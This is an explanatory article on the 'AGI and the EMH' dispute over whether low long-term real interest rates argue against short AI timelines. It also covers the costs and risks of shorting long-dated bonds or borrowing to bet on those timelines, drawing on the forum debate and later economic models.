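# Shorting Long-Dated Bonds on Short AI Timelines: The "AGI and the EMH" Dispute

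## What did the post argue, and which trades did it recommend?

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that long-term interest rates would already be high if investors expected transformative AI (AI that changes the economy as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did) within a few decades. Rates were low, so the three suggested that anyone who still expected it soon consider betting against long-dated government bonds, or borrowing long-term to spend now. AI researchers and bond traders have disputed that advice ever since.

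In the title, AGI stands for artificial general intelligence and EMH for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect public information, so no one can expect to beat the market systematically. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, later gave the post one of the $50,000 first prizes in its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest. The three authors turned the post into an academic paper in November of that year.

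### Bonds, yields and short sales

A bond is a loan that the lender can sell. The borrower (here the US government, whose bonds are called Treasuries) promises payments on fixed dates. Those payments stay the same when the bond is sold, but its price can change. The yield is the yearly return a buyer gets by paying today's price and holding the bond to the end, so a lower price means a higher yield. A bond that pays a single $100 in thirty years costs about $55 at a yield of 2% and about $23 at 5%. If yields rise from 2% to 5%, the bond loses 58% of its value, even though the government has missed no payment.

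Duration measures that sensitivity as roughly the percentage by which a bond's price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. It differs from the time to maturity because most bonds also pay interest along the way. The estimate works well for small rises in yield but overstates the loss from large ones, a discrepancy traders call convexity. For the bond above, which has a duration of about 29, the estimated loss from a three-point rise is 88%, or 1.5 times the true loss.

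Most bonds are nominal, meaning they promise a set number of dollars regardless of inflation. The real interest rate is the nominal rate minus expected inflation, which nobody observes directly. Inflation-linked bonds avoid this problem because their payments rise with consumer prices, so their yield is a market measure of the real rate. The US Treasury has issued them since 1997 as TIPS. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) acknowledge in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, the academic version of the post, that this measure is slightly impure because investors also want compensation for risk and for the thinner market in these bonds.

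To short a bond, a trader borrows it, sells it and later buys it back to return it. The trader profits if yields rise, because the bond then costs less to buy back, and loses money if yields fall. Inverse exchange-traded funds, which anyone can buy like a share, do this on an investor's behalf and deliver minus one, two or three times an index's return each day.

### Why AI would raise real rates

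The theory starts from a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth rate. ρ is time discounting, or how much less a person values next year than this one, and σ is how strongly people want to smooth consumption over time. Chow and colleagues set σ at 1 and ρ at 0.01. Growth of 2% then gives a real rate of 0.01 + 0.02, or 3%. Growth of 30%, the threshold for "explosive growth" that they take from the researcher Tom Davidson, gives 31%.

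The post argues that people who expect to be many times richer in ten years have little reason to save now and would rather borrow against their future wealth. With fewer willing lenders and more borrowers, interest rates have to rise until lending and borrowing balance again.

Extinction enters through ρ. Time discounting covers ordinary impatience and also the chance of not being alive to enjoy the money, and a person who may well be dead next year has no more reason to save than one who is about to be rich. The academic version shows this with the Euler equation, of which the Ramsey rule is a simplified form:

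1 = βδ · E[u′(C₁)/u′(C₀)] · (1 + r)

β stands for impatience, δ for the probability of surviving to the next period, and u′(C) for the value of one more dollar to someone who already consumes C. If consumption stays flat, the term in square brackets equals 1 and the equation reduces to 1 + r = 1/(βδ). With β at 0.99 and certain survival, the real rate is 1%. Add a 5% yearly risk of extinction, so that δ is 0.95, and it goes to 6.3%. Chow and colleagues define ρ as −ln(βδ), which makes a lower chance of survival the same thing as a higher ρ.

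Chow and colleagues focus on bonds rather than share prices mainly because a boom and a catastrophe would both push real rates in the same direction. Shares in an AI company would be worth nothing if AI killed everyone, as they point out in a companion post. Even if it didn't, a government might seize the profits, or the winning company might not be publicly traded. Faster growth would also raise both a company's future profits and the rate at which investors discount them, so its share price could rise or fall.

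Chow and colleagues compared the yields of inflation-linked bonds in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada with later growth, and found that higher real rates went with higher growth over the next ten to twenty years. They ran no formal tests in the post, and they warn that the periods overlap and the four economies move together, so the chart contains far fewer independent observations than data points. They found essentially no direct evidence on how extinction risk affects real rates, so they relied on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people whose life expectancy rose with a new AIDS therapy saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less in the future when they expect a shorter life, but they don't show that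 a whole economy's interest rate responds to a shared risk of death.

### The model and its numbers

The Ramsey rule assumes that everyone knows what will happen, so for their main estimate the authors built a model in which transformative AI arrives with some probability each year. They based the probabilities on a 2022 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher whose median date was then 2040, and smoothed them to 2% a year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year through 2052. If AI arrives, the model gives a 15% chance that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals at odds with human values, and kills everyone. The 15% was the median estimate of the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. In the other 85% of cases, growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year.

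With no prospect of transformative AI the model gives a real rate of 2.8% at every horizon. With Cotra's probabilities the 30-year rate comes to 5.9%. The authors then made the timelines longer and shorter:

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate | Resulting rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.8% |
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points | 3.3% |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points | 3.9% |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | about 3 points | 5.9% |
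| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points | 9.3% |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points | 15.8% |

The arithmetic behind these figures starts with Cotra's yearly chances of transformative AI, which compound to about 63% over thirty years and leave a 37% chance that it doesn't arrive. If it doesn't, a promise of one inflation-adjusted dollar in thirty years is worth about 43 cents today. The promise is worth nothing if everyone is dead, and very little to people whose incomes have been growing by 30% a year. So it is worth roughly 0.37 × 43, or 16 cents, and 16 cents that grow to a dollar in thirty years earn 6.3% a year. The authors report that rate for the case in which AI is certain to be misaligned. The dollar keeps a small value in the boom scenarios, which brings the baseline rate down to 5.9%.

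This also explains why the outcome of AI hardly affects the result. Raising the chance of misalignment from 0% to 100% moves the real rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, because a distant dollar loses most of its value whether or not AI is aligned. The rate depends almost entirely on timing. As a rule of thumb, it rises by about the yearly probability of transformative AI. A 50% chance within five years is about 13% a year, and a 50% chance within ten years is about 7%.

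The actual 30-year real rate in the US was 1.6% at the end of 2022. It had averaged 0.7% over that year and had been below zero as recently as March. In autumn 2021 the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. Real rates had never gone above 5% in the authors' data. The authors attributed the rise of about two points during 2022 to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy, and thought that changing views about AI were a much less plausible cause.

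Even with no AI, the model's rate is 1.2 points above the actual rate, a known weakness of simple models of this kind, and "AGI and the EMH" asks readers to compare the scenarios and ignore the level. But that error is larger than the effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043, so an actual rate of 1.6% is little evidence of whether investors gave it a modest chance within twenty years. If the model is roughly right, the rate is strong evidence that investors did not give transformative AI even odds within five or ten years, because no plausible error in the level would hide a gap of 6.5 or 13 points. Under Cotra's timelines, the model still predicted a rise of 2.1 points after adding a 20% chance that the economy stagnates by 2053.

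Those timelines no longer count as short. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later essay about Cotra's forecasts on the blog Astral Codex Ten, places current discussion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Many of the people the advice now applies to belong in the bottom rows of the table.

### Long timelines or a mistaken market

The post offers two explanations for the gap between the model and the market. Either transformative AI is probably a long way off and low rates correctly reflect that, or investors are badly underestimating how soon it will come and long-term real rates are too low.

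Chow and colleagues start from the first reading. Government bond markets are among the most liquid in the world, and anyone who saw a mispricing this large would have a strong reason to trade on it. The idea was also public. In a reply to commenters, they pointed to the asset manager Cathie Wood, who expected AGI within 6 to 12 years, and to Masayoshi Son, who raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund on the premise that superintelligence would arrive by 2047. They also concede a point the economist Eugene Fama made in 1970, that nobody can test whether prices are right without assuming some model of what the right price would be. A third reading is therefore possible, in which investors do expect AI but the Ramsey rule poorly predicts what they would then do with their bonds.

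Chow, commenting on the forum as tmychow, later said the advice depends on what a reader believes. Someone who thinks timelines are short should save less or borrow more. Someone who also thinks other investors will realise this a meaningful amount of time before AI arrives should short Treasuries. Someone who thinks investors ought to have realised it already should reconsider their timelines.

### Betting on higher rates

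"AGI and the EMH" suggests that private investors either short LTPZ, an exchange-traded fund that holds long-dated TIPS and has a duration of 20, or buy an inverse Treasury fund. The inverse funds TBF, TBT and TTT return minus one, minus two and minus three times the daily return on Treasuries with more than twenty years to run, which have a duration of about 18. A short position in LTPZ gains when real yields rise, while the inverse funds gain when nominal yields rise and so also depend on expected inflation.

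Chow and colleagues estimate returns by multiplying duration by the three-point rise that Cotra's timelines imply. LTPZ would fall by 20 × 3, or 60%. TTT would gain 3 × 18 × 3, or 162%, a return they call "mouth-watering". They also estimate the loss across the whole market. Privately held Treasuries had an average duration of about 4 and a total value of about $17 trillion, so a three-point rise would take 12% off their value, or $2.04 trillion. Bonds with more than ten years to run account for 55% of that sensitivity. If only those bonds fell, the loss would be about $1.1 trillion, which they round down to $1 trillion. This is the loss to bondholders, and short sellers could hope to collect much less.

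The authors say these figures are first-order approximations. With convexity included, a bond with a single payment and a duration close to that of LTPZ would lose about 44%, not 60%, if its yield rose from 1.6% to 4.6%. Halperin, replying on the forum as basil.halperin, also accepted that the return on a fund that resets its leverage daily depends on the path yields take, even before fees.

The 162% return also has no stated time period. It would be spectacular over one year, but over ten years it comes to about 10% a year. Halperin told readers who found such totals unimpressive that the total matters less than the return for the risk taken, which depends on how sure the investor is. At least one prominent AI safety researcher, Paul Christiano, had already made the trade. He had written publicly that he was short 30-year government bonds, though the position was a very small part of his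 bets on an AI boom.

### Borrowing long and spending now

The other recommendation, borrowing, doesn't depend on investors changing their minds. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance of human extinction next year and otherwise expects the same income as this year. At a real rate of 0%, a $10 loan costs them $5 in expectation, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will be alive to repay it. The loan stays attractive until the rate reaches 100%, when they would have a 50% chance of repaying $20, or $10 on average. For a yearly extinction risk p, the break-even rate is p/(1 − p), so a 5% risk justifies borrowing at up to about 5.3%, before any allowance for impatience.

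The same advice applies to the good outcome, because borrowers who are about to become rich will find their loans easy to repay. Chow and colleagues mainly have philanthropy in mind. They suggest that donors with short timelines borrow at today's low rates to fund, for example, AI safety research. They call this "impatient philanthropy", a reference to the economist Phil Trammell's argument that patient donors should let their money earn interest for a long time before they spend it. Donors can also follow the reasoning without borrowing, by spending their savings faster than they would if they discounted the future at the market rate.

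Halperin sees the two trades as closely related. Selling a borrowed bond brings in cash today in exchange for an obligation later, much as a loan does. If other investors come to agree before AI arrives, the short seller profits. If they never do and the world ends, Halperin argues, the short seller has had a cheap loan that never needs repaying. The comparison holds only if the short seller can spend the proceeds of the sale, which depends on the broker's terms.

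### The authors' own caveats

Chow and colleagues say the short sale is risky for anyone who is not certain of short timelines. They expect it to appeal without reservation only to people who have that certainty, are indifferent to risk, or can borrow at the risk-free rate without penalty. Rates may fall before they rise, and a trader who runs out of cash in the meantime has to close the position at a loss, even if the forecast later proves right.

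They also limit the claim to extreme outcomes. Halperin wrote that they had in mind something close to a tenfold increase in growth, or death. The argument is weaker for smaller changes, and it would not apply at all if AI failed to raise growth.

The last caveat concerns a fast takeoff, or "foom", in which the world goes from ordinary conditions to overwhelmingly capable AI in days or months, with little warning. If such an AI were misaligned, everyone might die before bond prices moved, and the short seller would never collect. The authors think this is a good reason not to short bonds only for the few people who both expect a very sudden takeoff and deeply doubt that investors would see anything coming. Even then, the case for borrowing holds, because a borrower who spends the money today benefits before the takeoff.

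## If AI is close, would long-term rates rise in time for the bet to pay?

Shorting long-dated bonds pays off only if enough people come to expect transformative AI while there is still time to collect the profit, and if they respond by saving less or borrowing more. Either response pushes rates up.

### The fear of ending up poorer

The post's model allows two outcomes once AI arrives, a boom or extinction. It leaves out the possibility that people lose their jobs to AI and get no share of the new wealth. People who fear that have a reason to save more, and even a small fear of it can offset the effect of a large hope of becoming rich, which is a reason to save less.

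Log utility, which the model assumes by setting σ at 1, shows why. It makes the value of one more dollar inversely proportional to what a person already consumes. To someone ten times richer than today, an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much. To someone ten times poorer, it is worth ten times as much. Suppose an investor sees ten chances in eleven of becoming ten times richer and one in eleven of becoming ten times poorer. A safe dollar in that future is then worth, on average,

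10/11 × 0.1 + 1/11 × 10 = 1

times what it is worth today. That is the same value as if nothing were going to change, so the investor has no reason to save less. The real rate stays where it would be with no growth at all, even though the investor's consumption rises about ninefold on average.

The result depends on how bad the decline is. If the bad outcome only halves consumption, its probability must be 47% to cancel the effect on rates of a possible tenfold rise. A stronger wish to smooth consumption lowers the required probability. With σ at 2, a 1-in-101 chance of becoming ten times poorer is enough.

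Chow and colleagues concede the point in their academic paper. If growth is uncertain and follows a lognormal distribution with variance v, the Ramsey rule becomes

r = ρ + σg − ½σ²v

so news that raises both expected growth and its variance can lower the real rate. With σ at 1, though, the standard deviation of growth would have to reach about 75 percentage points a year to bring the rate from 31% back down to 3%. Extinction risk has no such offset, because it leaves nobody behind to be poor.

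A 2026 model by Wachter and Wachter suggests that the offset could be large at less extreme growth rates. Expected long-term growth in their model is about 7% a year, with substantial risk around it. Under the Ramsey rule with σ at 1, a rise in growth from 2% to 7% would add about five percentage points to the real rate. In their model, the risk-free rate rises by only about half a point, while the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises by about three points.

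### Who gets the gains, and who holds the bonds

Chow and colleagues considered inequality in the original post. They argued that asset prices roughly reflect a wealth-weighted average of investors, so if only a small elite became extremely rich, its wish to spend early would still dominate prices. They also thought the economy could not grow 30% a year without benefiting everyone.

A forum commenter who trades global interest rates for a large hedge fund doubted that higher growth reliably means higher real yields, because the gains might go to rich people, who save much of what they receive, and because central banks would resist a rise in rates. The point about central banks is weaker for long bonds. A central bank can hold real rates away from the level that saving and investment would produce while prices and wages adjust, but that power fades over a decade or more. It could still delay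 the rise, and a short seller who needs rates to rise before AI arrives may not be able to wait.

In two models by the economist Caleb Maresca, the effect of AI expectations on interest rates depends heavily on who gains from AI and who holds bonds. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that AI replaces all human labour and that workers' wages go to whoever controls the AI. A parameter λ sets how strongly each household's share depends on the capital it owns when AI arrives. At λ = 0 everyone gets an equal share, at 1 shares are proportional to wealth, and above 1 the rich get more than their proportion. The table gives interest rates in the model's first year under two sets of AI forecasts, Cotra's and those of the forecasting platform Metaculus. The Metaculus forecasts put more probability on AI arriving in the next few years.

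| Sharing of AI labour | 1-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | 1-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (λ = 0) | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Proportional to wealth (λ = 1) | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| Strongly favours the rich (λ = 4) | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

Households in this model initially save about 80% of output, yet interest rates still rise. A household's share of AI labour depends only on its capital, which doesn't include bonds. Lending means giving up some of that share, so bonds have to pay much more to attract anyone. Maresca calls the savings rates extreme and expects real households to react less. The treatment of bonds matters more for a short seller. If bonds also counted towards the share, households would compete for them too, the premium would disappear, and all that saving would push interest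 rates down.

Maresca's next paper reached nearly the opposite result. According to its abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the risk-free rate falls to near zero as growth rises from 2% to 11% in a model with different kinds of households. Yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if the economy adopts AI very quickly. In the July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi explain that good news about AI shifts wealth towards households that own risky assets, and lowers the expected consumption of the households whose demand sets the price of safe bonds. This weakens the argument based on a wealth-weighted average, because the people who expect to become rich may own mostly shares, while the people who buy bonds fear for their wages.

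Growth of 11% is well below the 30% in the post, so the model doesn't refute the claim about explosive growth. But many people with short timelines would call 11% growth transformative, and the short loses money in that scenario.

### What a future dollar will buy

The January 2025 Marginal Revolution post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* quotes another objection from the writer Nicholas Decker, who points out that growth brings better goods as well as more of them. If quality improves greatly while prices stay the same, a dollar buys more satisfaction later than it does now. People would then save more, and rates could fall as AGI approaches.

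Chow and colleagues accept a milder version, citing work by Phil Trammell in which a steady supply of new goods keeps the value of an extra dollar high however rich people become. They add that if people cared only about how their consumption compared with the average, a boom that lifted everyone equally would give nobody a reason to save less. In both cases, a boom would leave real rates unchanged, but the risk of extinction would still raise them. Decker's argument requires the stronger claim that improvements in quality outpace the effect of having more. That is plausible for someone saving for a medical treatment that doesn't exist yet, but harder to believe of a whole economy growing at 30%.

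### Growth expectations and real rates in the data

Theory doesn't settle whether rates would rise, so the historical record matters. In the academic paper, Chow and colleagues compared ten-year real rates with professional forecasters' expectations of growth over the next ten years, using surveys covering 89 countries. Every estimate of the relationship was positive. On average, one extra percentage point of expected growth went with about half a point on the real rate, which is half of what the Ramsey rule predicts with σ at 1. If that ratio held for a jump in expected growth from 2% to 30%, real rates would rise by about 15 points.

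However, the ratio is estimated from much smaller changes in expected growth. The paper excludes cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a point between surveys, though it reports that including them does not change the signs of the estimates. Expected growth explains at most a tenth of the changes in real rates. A test of causation using patent announcements was unfinished in the November 2023 draft.

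In an April 2023 reply to the original post, a forum member writing as Jakob offered two other explanations for the link between growth and interest rates. Both have drifted down for decades, so the many observations may amount to little more than two trends. The paper's use of changes instead of levels partly addresses this. He also suggested that good investment opportunities could raise both borrowing and later growth, without any change in savers' behavior. That weakens the case for the Ramsey rule but helps the short seller, because AI companies that borrow to build would also push rates up. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models such a build-out. In the model, optimism raises investment demand and the real rate, but once the capital is in place, the rate settles at a lower level than before. A thirty-year yield averages over both periods, so it would rise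 less than a short-term one.

The evidence supports a positive link in ordinary times, but it has little bearing on the case where the models disagree, in which most of the gains go to people who don't hold bonds.

### Who pays the trader?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects a fast takeoff, argued on the forum that the trade would fail even if rates would rise once investors expected AI soon. He imagined a trader who learns from an infallible source that everyone will die in 2030. Over the next two years, that trader can profit only if other investors change their minds, and Yudkowsky saw no reason why they would. Even if alarming results from new AI models persuaded a few, the bet would be a bad one for them, because they would die before they could enjoy the money if they were right, and be embarrassed and lose their jobs if they were wrong. He expected the best-informed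 bond traders to spend the final week on holiday with their families.

This argument rests on an account of why prices move ahead of events. Traders normally buy early because they expect the event to happen in public, everyone to agree that it happened, and the price to move in their favour. Extinction would remove this reason to buy early, since nobody would be left to agree. Yudkowsky allowed that prices could still move early for an asteroid, because people could agree in advance that it was coming, but he doubted that they would ever agree about AI two years ahead.

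Jakob reached a similar conclusion by backward induction, which means starting at the last day and reasoning back. Patient investors would pay about $99 today for a machine that is certain to pay out $100, plus fair compensation for the wait, at some unknown date. But if the machine pays out one day after transformative AI arrives, its owner will be either dead or too rich to care. Whoever holds it on the last day gets nothing of value, so nobody should buy it the day before, or the day before that, and its price today is zero. If informed investors won't bet, Jakob argued, only ordinary savers can move rates. World balance sheets come to at least $500 trillion, so tens of millions of people would have to change how much they save.

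But a thirty-year bond also pays out after AI arrives. By the same induction, no informed investor should want to own one at today's price, and if informed investors held most of the long bonds, their selling alone would raise yields. Jakob's conclusion therefore also requires that the bonds be held by people who will not act on a forecast about AI. Commenters gave some reasons to believe this. Pension funds hold long bonds to meet obligations decades away, and a fund that stopped providing for the years after 2045 might be breaking the law. Regulation requires other institutions to hold government debt. Hedge funds care about next year's price.

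### Warnings before the end

Yudkowsky's critics replied that AI would probably become hard to ignore before any takeoff. Growth might accelerate first, or AI might make terrorism or war more dangerous, and either would give investors public evidence they could agree on. Joel Becker, another forum member, found it odd to be confident that the few traders needed to move the market would still not have noticed by the time artists were storming parliament and accountants were out of work.

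Chow, Halperin and Mazlish answered more generally that every trade against the market relies on the price later moving to the right level, so the objection would rule out all such trades. That reply works for a gradual takeoff but not for sudden extinction, where Yudkowsky gives a specific reason why the price never gets there. The academic paper also cites a model in which rates rise even though consumers are completely short-sighted, because financial markets are forward-looking. That model assumes investors will act on what they foresee, which Yudkowsky and Jakob deny.

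The hedge-fund trader wrote that rates markets rarely price in anything, even a known event, more than a year or two ahead, and gave the Y2K computer bug and contested elections in Italy and France as examples. If that is right, a short seller with a ten-year timeline might wait eight years for the price to move, and a pandemic or a war could ruin the position in the meantime.

Halperin's comparison of a short sale with a cheap loan shows that a person who privately knows the world will end soon can profit, if someone will lend on those terms. But it does little to support the claim about markets. Each borrower's gain is limited to what they can usefully spend, and they can't reinvest it in a larger bet, so a few thousand people could borrow this way without moving the price of Treasuries.

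Yudkowsky and Jakob's argument depends on AI arriving before most investors agree that it is coming. Their opponents' argument depends on a period, preferably of years, when AI visibly changes growth or danger while bond markets still function and money still buys things. Short timelines alone don't establish either premise, since someone who expects AI in five years could expect it to come gradually or suddenly.

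### What the winnings are worth

The date of the payoff also affects its value. The short makes money when investors come to expect extinction or abundance, the futures in which extra money does the least good. Under log utility, $1,000 won just as a person's income rises tenfold is worth as much as $100 today. If the short is as likely to make money in that future as to lose money in one where nothing has changed, the gain must be ten times the loss for the bet to break even.

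Money is worth more in worlds where AI comes late, because people there still have ordinary careers and need to pay for retirement. In those worlds, a short seller may also have lost money for years. Marcel D, a forum member, described a related problem in which a few early believers push yields up, but yields then stall because nobody else joins them for a long time. By the time the investor profits, he has an eight-figure fortune and three years of normal life left. Investors who expect yields to stall have less reason to make the bet, which makes a stall more likely.

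The argument is weaker if yields rise well before AI changes the economy, since the trader can then spend the profit at its full value. A donor to AI safety might value money most in the last years before AI arrives. Some investors with short timelines also expect property to keep its value afterwards. One commenter who knew many of them said they bet through AI shares, where the returns were better, and had already made a lot of money. Jakob himself said he had granted only for the sake of argument that money becomes nearly worthless.

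### Do bond traders think about AI at all?

In the most popular reply on the forum, a commenter questioned whether market prices reflected any view on AI timelines. The commenter argued that prices combine what traders think, and that a search of trading firms' internal messages would turn up no probability of transformative AI. The hedge-fund trader agreed that nobody in rates markets was talking about AI raising growth. Another commenter wrote that nobody at the trading firm Jane Street makes bets on interest rates that could last for years, and that an employee who wanted to would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere.

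"AGI and the EMH" answered that many market participants did think about AI, and that prices depend on the incentives of the best-informed traders, not on how many people hold a view. A price can move without much trading if everyone revises their view at once. A critic objected that sceptics with far more money would take the other side. The critic's argument is stronger while opinion is divided, because a minority can move a market this large only if others stop trading against it.

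Both sides cited the Covid pandemic. Forum members were warning about the virus by 26 January 2020, and US shares began to crash on 20 February. Yudkowsky took the delay as proof that markets can be oblivious. Others replied that investors had waited for confirmed spread in several countries, which came the week of the crash. Either way, the market was weeks late and caught up once the evidence was public. That fits Yudkowsky's account of how markets learn, but it also suggests they would react quickly to a visible acceleration in growth.

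Some bond investors now consider AI, so the claim that they never do is out of date. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, from one of the world's largest bond managers, argues that AI may lower real rates over the medium term even if it raises growth in the long run, because people will save as a precaution and government finances will look healthier. PIMCO sells bond funds, so this conclusion suits it. Still, the paper's argument means that some investors may take AI seriously and buy the bonds that Chow and colleagues wanted to short.

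If informed traders can't profit from what they know, low rates are weak evidence about when AI will arrive. Jakob compared the rates to a poll of upper-middle-class consumers in the US and Europe. The short can pay if warnings come years ahead and traders can act on them, but in that case today's low rates are some evidence against short timelines.

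## What would a short position or a long loan cost?

Waiting for yields to rise costs money. In the meantime, a short seller owes the bond's lender every payment due on the bond, usually plus a fee, and earns only the interest on the cash from the sale. A short seller who is right that yields will rise can therefore still lose money if the rise takes too long.

### Carry and speed

For small moves, the yearly return on a short is roughly

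duration × yearly rise in yield − the bond's yield + interest on cash − fees

Everything after the first term is the carry, or what the position earns or costs each year if yields do not move.

In the comments on the original post, forum member Benjamin Todd calculated that the 30-year Treasury yielded 3.5% while his broker paid 3.8% on cash, so holding the short seemed to earn a little. Another member, Simon_M, objected that 3.8% was only the current overnight rate. Traders who swap fixed payments for floating ones expected overnight rates to average about 2.9% over thirty years. Todd then redid the calculation for futures, which are contracts to trade at a set price on a later date and need only a small deposit. He found that the short would cost 0.6% a year to hold (3.5% − 2.9%).

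He then supposed that yields rise by two percentage points. At a duration of 20, the position gains 40%. If the rise takes twenty years, the gain is 2% a year and the net return is 1.4% a year. If it takes five, the net return is 7.4% a year. The table also covers two other speeds and shows how a 7% borrow fee would change the returns.

| Time for yields to rise two points | Yearly gain from the rise | After −0.6% carry | After a further 7% borrow fee |
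|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40% | 39.4% | 32.4% |
| 5 years | 8% | 7.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 years | 4% | 3.4% | −3.6% |
| 20 years | 2% | 1.4% | −5.6% |

The return on a short position depends on how soon yields rise. The carry in Todd's example is trivial, since a yield increase of 0.03 percentage points a year covers it. But a trader who opens the position nine years early earns only 3.4% a year, even if the whole increase comes in the tenth year.

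### Borrow fees, and the cheaper short

The 7% figure comes from a commenter who looked up the cost of borrowing LTPZ, the fund of inflation-linked bonds that Chow and colleagues suggested shorting. At a duration of 20, yields must rise 0.35 points a year to cover that fee alone. Over ten years that comes to 3.5 points, more than the rise Chow and colleagues derived from Cotra's timelines. The short seller also owes the bonds' real yield and inflation adjustment.

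Borrow fees change with demand, so the 7% quoted in early 2023 may not apply at other times. High fees on bond funds go back to at least 2014, when the data company IHS Markit found that six of the twenty US exchange-traded funds with the highest borrow fees were bond funds. It suggested that investors were shorting the funds to bet on rising rates because shorting the bonds themselves was awkward.

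A reply proposed TLT, a fund of ordinary long-dated Treasuries, as a reasonably affordable short. But TLT's price depends on nominal yields. If AI makes goods cheaper, expected inflation could fall by as much as the real rate rises, and the short would earn nothing. One commenter imagined nominal rates of 5% with prices falling 25% a year. The real rate would then be about 30%, but a nominal short would gain almost nothing from it. Halperin doubted that central banks would allow deflation. If he is right, the nominal short is the better value at those fees.

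### Curvature

"AGI and the EMH" estimates a 60% gain from shorting LTPZ, but correcting for convexity reduces that to about 44%. The same correction reduces Todd's estimate from 40% to about 32% for someone who sells short once and waits.

It also enlarges the short seller's losses when yields fall. If the yield on a 20-year bond with a single payment drops three points, from 1.6% to −1.4%, the bond gains 82%. Real yields that low are plausible, given what Britain paid on its 50-year bond in 2021.

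### Funds that reset every day

Investors who buy the inverse funds TBF, TBT or TTT pay no borrow fee, but the funds charge about 1% a year. The funds also reset their leverage every day, so their return over longer periods depends on the index's daily moves as well as its overall change.

Suppose an index of bond prices rises 10% one day and falls 9.1% the next, returning to its starting point. A fund that returns minus three times the index's daily change loses 30%, then gains 27.3% on what remains, and ends 11% down although the index is unchanged. If the index instead falls 10% on both days, the fund gains 30% each day for a total gain of 69%, more than three times the index's 19% loss.

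With continuous resetting, and leaving out interest and fees, such a fund ends at

(P₁/P₀)⁻³ × e^(−6s²T)

times its starting value, where P₁/P₀ is the final index level over the initial one, s is the index's yearly volatility and T is the number of years. The first factor rewards a sustained fall in bond prices. The second shrinks with every swing in either direction. At a volatility of 15%, it takes about 13% a year, and the index has to fall 4.4% a year before the fund breaks even. For a minus-one-times fund the exponent is only −s²T, and the loss is about 2% a year. The commenter who found the 7% fee put the hidden costs of such funds at 1% to 4% a year, which fits TBF but looks low for TTT.

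Wei Dai, a forum member, compared this arithmetic with TTT's actual record. From the start of 2019 to the start of 2023, the yield on 20-year Treasuries rose by about one point. By the method in "AGI and the EMH", TTT should have gained 54%. It lost about 20%, because yields fell a long way before they rose. Dai added that the same reasoning would justify buying a triple-leveraged share fund, since a 10% annual return on shares would become 30% a year, or a gain of 1,278% over a decade.

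The commenter galambo replied with the example of 2022, when yields rose for most of the year. TLT lost 31% and TTT gained 150%, well over three times as much. But galambo still agreed with Dai, because long Treasuries have historically returned about 5% a year and a triple short pays three times that.

Tsalikis and Papadopoulos, in *Can shorting leveraged exchange-traded fund pairs be a profitable trade?*, tested the opposite side of this bet by shorting a leveraged fund and its inverse together. That position profits when an index swings a lot but ends near where it started, and loses when the index makes a large cumulative move. Borrow fees removed much of the profit. An owner of TTT has the reverse exposure, so the fund suits someone who expects yields to rise quickly and steadily, but is a poor fit for someone who expects them to rise eventually.

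### Pricing a 50-50 bet

A forum member writing as Habryka tried to calculate an expected return from the authors' 162% figure. TTT had lost about 85% over the previous ten years, so he assumed that a buyer would lose 80% if AI did not arrive and gain 162% if it did, and he gave the two outcomes even odds. For a $10,000 stake, he subtracted the $8,000 loss in the bad case from the $26,200 in the good case and got $18,200, a gain of 82%.

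That sum counts both outcomes as if both would happen. The investor ends with either $26,200 or $2,000. The average is $14,100, an expected gain of 41% over ten years, or about 3.5% a year. The bet breaks even at a 33% chance of winning and would need an 81% chance to match shares that return 8% a year.

Halperin thought the return for the risk taken mattered more than the total return. The usual measure of this is the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above cash divided by volatility. With a volatility of 15%, Todd's short has a ratio of about 0.1 if yields take twenty years to rise and 0.5 if they take five, compared with a historical ratio of roughly 0.4 for US shares. Halperin's point therefore strengthens the case for the short only for investors who expect a fast rise. Dai objected that an investor who is certain where yields will end up can still lose money before they get there, and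 that "AGI and the EMH" did not include even a rough estimate of the risk-adjusted return.

### Recessions, and owning fewer bonds

Todd's larger worry was when the losses would come. In a recession yields might fall by one or two points, and a short with a duration of 20 would lose 20% to 40% just as shares fell and jobs became scarce. Long bonds usually cushion a portfolio in a recession, and a short seller gives up the cushion and takes on its opposite. (Losses on that scale also sit badly with his estimate that the short would be only a third as volatile as shares.)

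A short position in long bonds may not profit even when a central bank is raising rates. The Federal Reserve raised its short-term rate by more than two percentage points between December 2015 and December 2018, and by four between 2004 and 2006. In both periods, according to galambo, a portfolio with 55% in shares and 45% in long Treasuries nearly matched one entirely in shares, and replacing the Treasuries with a bet against them did worse. Galambo told readers to assume that the dates were cherry-picked, but the two periods do show that short-term rates can rise a long way without long bonds losing much.

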